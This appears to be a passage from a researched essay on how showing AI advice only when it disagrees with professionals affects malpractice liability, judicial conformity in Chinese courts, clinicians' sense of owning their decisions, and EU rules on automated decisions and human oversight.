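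*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, had 282 participants act as jurors in a case where a radiologist found no bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with its result, and found no bleeding either time. In the first version, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second.

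The second figure is close to the 56% from the earlier experiment, in which jurors heard nothing about AI. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but an independent first reading appears to remove most of the penalty. This is an advantage for disagreement prompts, which always appear after the professional has recorded a finding. The jurors apparently gave the radiologist credit for looking a second time, although missing the bleeding twice could have seemed more careless. The researchers did not investigate why.

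The participants read about an invented case rather than sitting through a trial, where lawyers and expert witnesses would argue over the software's reliability. The experiments also share a bias with real lawsuits, which arise only when rejecting the software's advice turns out badly. A radiologist who rightly rejects a false alert spares a woman unnecessary tests, and that decision doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

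That imbalance matters most for safety nets. Their alerts are mostly false, so a radiologist with good judgment will overrule most of them. Each time, she runs a small risk that the software was right and she will be sued. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the radiologist's caution then leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendations includes a personal penalty of this kind.

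*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. If the software shows advice only when it disagrees with the radiologist, the record of that advice consists entirely of conflicts, each with her answer beside it. If the software withholds its advice, she hasn't rejected any, but its log may hold a correct prediction that the hospital chose to hide, and a patient's lawyer could ask why. The mock jurors did not consider a case like that.

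### Warnings that go to the judge's superiors

Some Chinese courts use "abnormal judgment warning" software, which compares a judgment with those in similar cases (The Diplomat, 2019). If the judgment differs significantly, the software automatically warns the judge's superiors, who can then review the judge's work. At the time, courts used it mainly to check sentences in criminal cases.

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (University of Cologne, 2026) draws on a scholar's fieldwork and describes warnings that appear when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose corrections. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and court authorities often decide which cases count as similar. One provincial High Court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

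Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a platform in the city of Yibin that lets each court choose in advance which kinds of case the software will flag. The software warns a higher-ranked court, where a person assesses the case. Yibin introduced the platform partly because senior officials had feared that others would see their supervision as illegitimate interference.

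These warnings work like a safety net, since the judge decides first and the software reacts only if her sentence departs from those in similar cases. But they lack a safety net's main protection, the professional's freedom to reject an alert and carry on. A judge who ignores a warning that her superiors can see may have to defend herself to them. If she changes the sentence, nobody can tell whether the similar cases persuaded her or she wanted to avoid a review. Stern, Liebman and colleagues caution in *Automating Fairness* that the growing interest in governing by algorithm could become entangled with attacks on the authority of judges.

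Even without a warning, advice that comes first can be hard to refuse. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (University of Cologne, 2026) reports fieldwork showing that Chinese prosecutors who saw an AI's recommended sentence before forming their own view had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. A court could avoid this anchoring by having the prosecutor or judge commit to a sentence first, as the draft-stage warnings do, and then showing the comparison only to that person.

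It would still be difficult to measure how well judges overrule such warnings, because no later test shows what the correct sentence was. Radiologists are easier to check, since a biopsy can show whether they were right to reject an alert. The software compares a judge's draft with what other judges did, so a judge who departs from them for a good reason triggers the same warning as one who has made a mistake.

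## Which decisions do professionals still regard as theirs?

A judge who changes a sentence after a software warning still signs the judgment, but she may no longer think of the sentence as hers. Decision ownership includes both making a decision and answering for it, and showing advice only in some cases can separate the two.

At the hospital with the chest X-rays, the doctor's part in the decision depends on the case. When the model reads an X-ray alone, she decides nothing about that patient, although someone at the hospital chose the cut-off that kept the X-ray from her. When the rule passes an X-ray to her, she makes the diagnosis, but the software selected the X-ray for her review. When she changes a finding after a prompt, she makes both the first and last decisions, but her reason for the change comes from the model.

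### Judging first, with few interruptions

In theory, conditional display protects professionals' ownership of their decisions. A doctor who has to record a finding before any advice can appear makes up her own mind first. When the software shows no advice, she has nothing to defer to, and if prompts are rare, most of her findings stand as she entered them.

In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) applied this thinking to the design of software that predicts how long a patient with severe heart failure would survive after receiving a mechanical heart pump. Earlier fieldwork had found that doctors regarded most of these patients as textbook cases, felt no need for software, and rarely made the implant decision at a computer. They were unlikely to consult a tool that gave predictions only on request.

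The researchers therefore built software that prepares the slides for the meeting where the team discusses candidates, and puts a small survival chart in the top right corner. They wanted doctors to pass over the chart when it matched their view and slow down when it didn't. Everyone in the room would see a conflict, which might push a senior doctor to explain her reasoning. A nurse could disagree with her by pointing to the chart, without claiming to know better.

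This display is technically always on, since every slide carries a prediction, and only the doctors' attention is meant to be conditional. It leaves more of the decision with them than a disagreement prompt does, because they choose which cases deserve a second look instead of following a rule. But it depends on someone noticing a chart in the corner.

Yang and colleagues took the design to three US hospitals, interviewed 17 clinicians from the heart-pump teams and showed the slides at two hospitals' meetings. Nobody objected to seeing a prediction, and the researchers saw no sign that clinicians feared the software would replace them. But the hospitals would not allow slides about patients they were currently treating, so the team used invented patients. A long, awkward silence followed each presentation, and clinicians said they couldn't decide about a patient they had never met. The same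 prediction led some to call an implant futile and others to call it urgent. The researchers could not tell whether the chart slowed people down only when it should, so although they explain how a tool might protect clinicians' ownership of decisions, they have not shown that this one did.

The interviews also show that people shared the decision unevenly before the software arrived. Senior cardiologists and surgeons chose which patients the meeting would discuss. A nurse practitioner said, "I don't select patients. But I do talk about it." Some of the less senior staff had gradually withdrawn from the decisions, and they hoped that slides would give their concerns more weight. The senior doctors wanted the software to do what these colleagues already did, which was to add context to a decision that the seniors would make. Those colleagues suspected that the seniors didn't always take their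 views into account.

### Silence that feels like approval

The opposing argument is that judging first gives the professional less control than it appears to. She decides each case, but the software selects which cases she sees or which of her findings someone should question. After a few months, she may start to feel that a finding with no alert has been checked.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda Health in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, the safety net that shows green, yellow and red results. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, she says its recommendations help her about half the time, but she likes having it anyway and compares it to "having a superior who says, 'you could do better there' or 'you're doing okay'". A clinician can enjoy that reassurance and still feel fully responsible, but the comparison is uncomfortable because a superior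 who approves a treatment plan, unlike the software, takes on some of the responsibility for it.

Comments that Korom and colleagues collected from Penda's clinicians suggest a similar shift. A clinician without AI Consult wrote that the record system offers no treatment options and that "The treatment depends on me." Clinicians who had the tool wrote that it helped them reach the right judgment, and one said it "Acts like a consultant in the room." Another complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing an injection, even when the notes explained that the patient couldn't keep medicine down. This clinician took an alert about a prescription as a mark against the prescriber, which was not unreasonable, since Penda was ranking its clinicians by how often they left red alerts unresolved.

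Those are a few comments from an anonymous survey that only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered. All 36 said the tool improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Fifteen were very satisfied with it and the other 21 were somewhat satisfied. Clinicians who had stopped paying attention to the alerts may have been less likely to answer the survey.

The heart surgeons whom Yang and colleagues interviewed described a slower loss of control over decisions. Insurers and public programmes compare the number of a surgeon's patients who die with the number a risk model predicted. One surgeon said that after a few bad outcomes in high-risk patients, the team has to take some lower-risk patients before it can accept another high-risk one. For some other heart operations, surgeons said, official risk models had become the centre of the meeting. The predicted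 risk affects which patients a surgeon is willing to take responsibility for even when it doesn't interrupt anyone, so a display that rarely interrupts doesn't prevent this effect.

### When a prompt changes the decision

Njeri described one decision that she changed. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. She says she would otherwise have sent him home.

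The software showed her where to look, but she made the finding and the referral, so it would be odd to say that the software made this decision. If she had heard nothing, she could have recorded that and kept to her diagnosis.

A radiologist may get an alert about a region where she sees nothing unusual even on a second look. She can recall the patient because the software flagged the region, a decision she can't defend with any observation of her own, or she can decide not to and carry the legal risk if the software was right. Professionals probably find it easiest to regard a decision as theirs after a prompt when they can check what it points to. Some of the Kenyan clinicians who followed only part of a red alert's advice may have been trying to keep the plan their own.

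### Cases the model hands back

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people feel about cases that a model passes to them. They recruited 196 people online to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as airplane or bear. The software used the approach of Raghu and colleagues, passing on a photograph when it estimated that a person was more likely than the model to classify it correctly.

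Each participant labelled 20 photographs. One group received photographs that they knew the software had passed on. A second group received the same kind of photographs without learning how the researchers had chosen them. The third group received a random selection.

| | Passed on, participants told | Passed on, participants not told | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
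| Confidence in own ability (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| Satisfaction with the task (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

People who received the passed-on photographs did better, felt more capable and were more satisfied, and knowing that the software had chosen the photographs for them made no detectable difference. Hemmer and colleagues drew on management research in which employees feel more responsible for results when their supervisors delegate to them. If that explained the result, people who knew about the software's choice should have felt more capable than people who didn't. The simpler explanation is that the software selected photographs that people are good at.

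The researchers argue that greater confidence improved people's accuracy. Their design can't establish this, because participants answered the questions about confidence after labelling all the photographs. An easier set of photographs could have raised both confidence and accuracy.

The participants also labelled a larger share of the photographs than they would have in a real division of labour. The model alone was right on 75.8% of the test photographs and on 60% of those it passed on. When people labelled the passed-on photographs, the combined accuracy was 80.0%. People were 24.5 points more accurate than the model on those photographs, so the overall gain of 4.2 points implies that the model passed on about 17% of the total, or one photograph in six. The informed participants labelled 20 photographs and saw only five that the model had already labelled. We don't know whether someone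 left with a sixth of her old job would be as satisfied, or whether a doctor would feel more capable if she handled only difficult cases.

### How much did the human contribute?

Responsibility can also be measured from behaviour. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the human's share of responsibility as

Resp = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*),

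where *X* is the person's final decision and *Y* the aid's output. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If we can predict the person's decision perfectly from the aid's output, the share is 0. If the output tells us nothing about her decision, the share is 1. Suppose that she and the aid each say yes half the time, and that her final answer matches the aid's in 90% of cases. The share is then 0.47.

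Douer and Meyer had 60 students inspect simulated factory items, shown as rectangles of different lengths, and reject the defective ones. A red or green square showed the aid's classification of every item. Some students could easily tell which items were defective and others could not, and each student worked with both a good aid and a poor one. Afterwards the students rated how much they had used the aid, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column of the table combines these answers, and a higher number means the students felt the aid contributed more.

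| Student's own ability | Aid | Share with ideal use of the aid | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' sense of how much they had contributed broadly matched their actual contribution. Only the students in the second row, who had low ability and a good aid, used the aid badly. They should have left almost everything to it, but they kept overruling it and did worse than if they had copied it every time.

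In the questionnaire, Douer and Meyer also asked students whether a human who works with the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". With the good aid, low-ability students rated their own contribution at 2.5 but the human's responsibility at 4.3. The gap is imprecise because the two questions were worded differently, and Douer and Meyer rescaled both ratings before comparing them. Still, it fits the idea that people can consider someone responsible for a decision to which that person contributed little.

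A doctor's share of responsibility under the formula can differ from her sense that the decisions are hers, as disagreement prompts show. In the first invented example, the doctor is right on 85% of cases and the model on 90%. Suppose that half of the X-rays show pneumonia and that the doctor and the model each miss pneumonia as often as they report it wrongly. Her share is 0 if she accepts every prompt and 50% if she accepts half of them without telling good prompts from bad. If she rejects every prompt, it is only 76%, although she made every decision and the model influenced none of them. Her share is below 100% because the model would have reached most of the same findings without her. The formula measures how much the results depend on having her there, so a doctor could find the number discouraging and still feel just as strongly that the decisions were hers.

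The alert threshold also affects how much people should contribute. Douer and Meyer calculated that low-ability students with a good aid should contribute 12% if the aid weighs errors as the students do. If its makers set it to flag 65% of sound items as well as nearly all defective ones, the students should contribute 73%, because a red square is then much weaker evidence of a defect.

### Asking about ownership directly

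None of these studies asked people whether the decisions felt like their own. Hemmer and colleagues measured confidence and satisfaction, Korom and colleagues measured perceived quality and satisfaction, and Yang and colleagues interviewed clinicians about accepting the tool. Douer and Meyer came closest, but their questions were mainly about contribution and their aid gave advice on every item. All of these are proxies, because a clinician can be satisfied with decisions she regards as the software's, or annoyed by a tool that leaves her entirely in charge.

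Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, make the same complaint about research on clinical software in general, and have written a 22-statement questionnaire to measure ownership directly. Nine statements are about whether the system steered the user, six are about responsibility, and seven are about ownership, including "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own." Separate scales for ownership and responsibility could identify clinicians who feel answerable for decisions that don't feel like theirs.

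The questionnaire had produced no results when the paper appeared in 2025, as the researchers were still collecting data from medical students and clinicians in Milan. Their study will not settle the argument about conditional display, because participants always receive advice. Each participant diagnoses ten cases, first with a single recommendation and then with two competing ones. Several of the questionnaire's statements would also need rewriting for a safety net, since they are about how the user felt about the system's suggestions, and a safety net makes no suggestions for most findings. The statement to test would be something like "When no alert appeared, I felt that the system had approved my finding."

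### Cases that no human judged

When the model handles a case alone, it makes little sense to ask the doctor whose decision it was, and the question becomes a legal one. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It in principle forbids organisations to make decisions about people by automated means alone if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. The rule could well cover a mammogram that software clears without a radiologist, or a recall that the model makes alone, as in the Dutch simulation.

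In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid EU limits on automated decisions by having a person sign off. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

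The Court's test is therefore how far the outcome follows the machine's output, not who formally decides. The case was about credit, and its reach in medicine is uncertain, but the test is easy to apply to the designs here. The German radiologists who rejected half of their alerts were plainly deciding for themselves. A doctor who signs a list of scans that the software has marked normal, without opening them, looks much more like the bank in that case.

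Where a contract or consent permits an automated decision, Article 22 also gives the person the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. These rights help a loan applicant, who knows that the bank has refused, more than a woman whose cancer the software has missed, because she receives a letter saying that all is well and has no reason to contest it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. A prompt that appears when the software disagrees with a doctor fits these requirements well, but withholding advice fits them less well, because she can't disregard or reverse a prediction she never sees. Someone else would have to review the hidden predictions.

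These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as credit, hiring and justice, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

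Article 14 does not require a person to judge every case. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A screening programme could therefore comply by having trained staff monitor the software as a whole while it clears individual mammograms. But according to Verboom, most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammograms.
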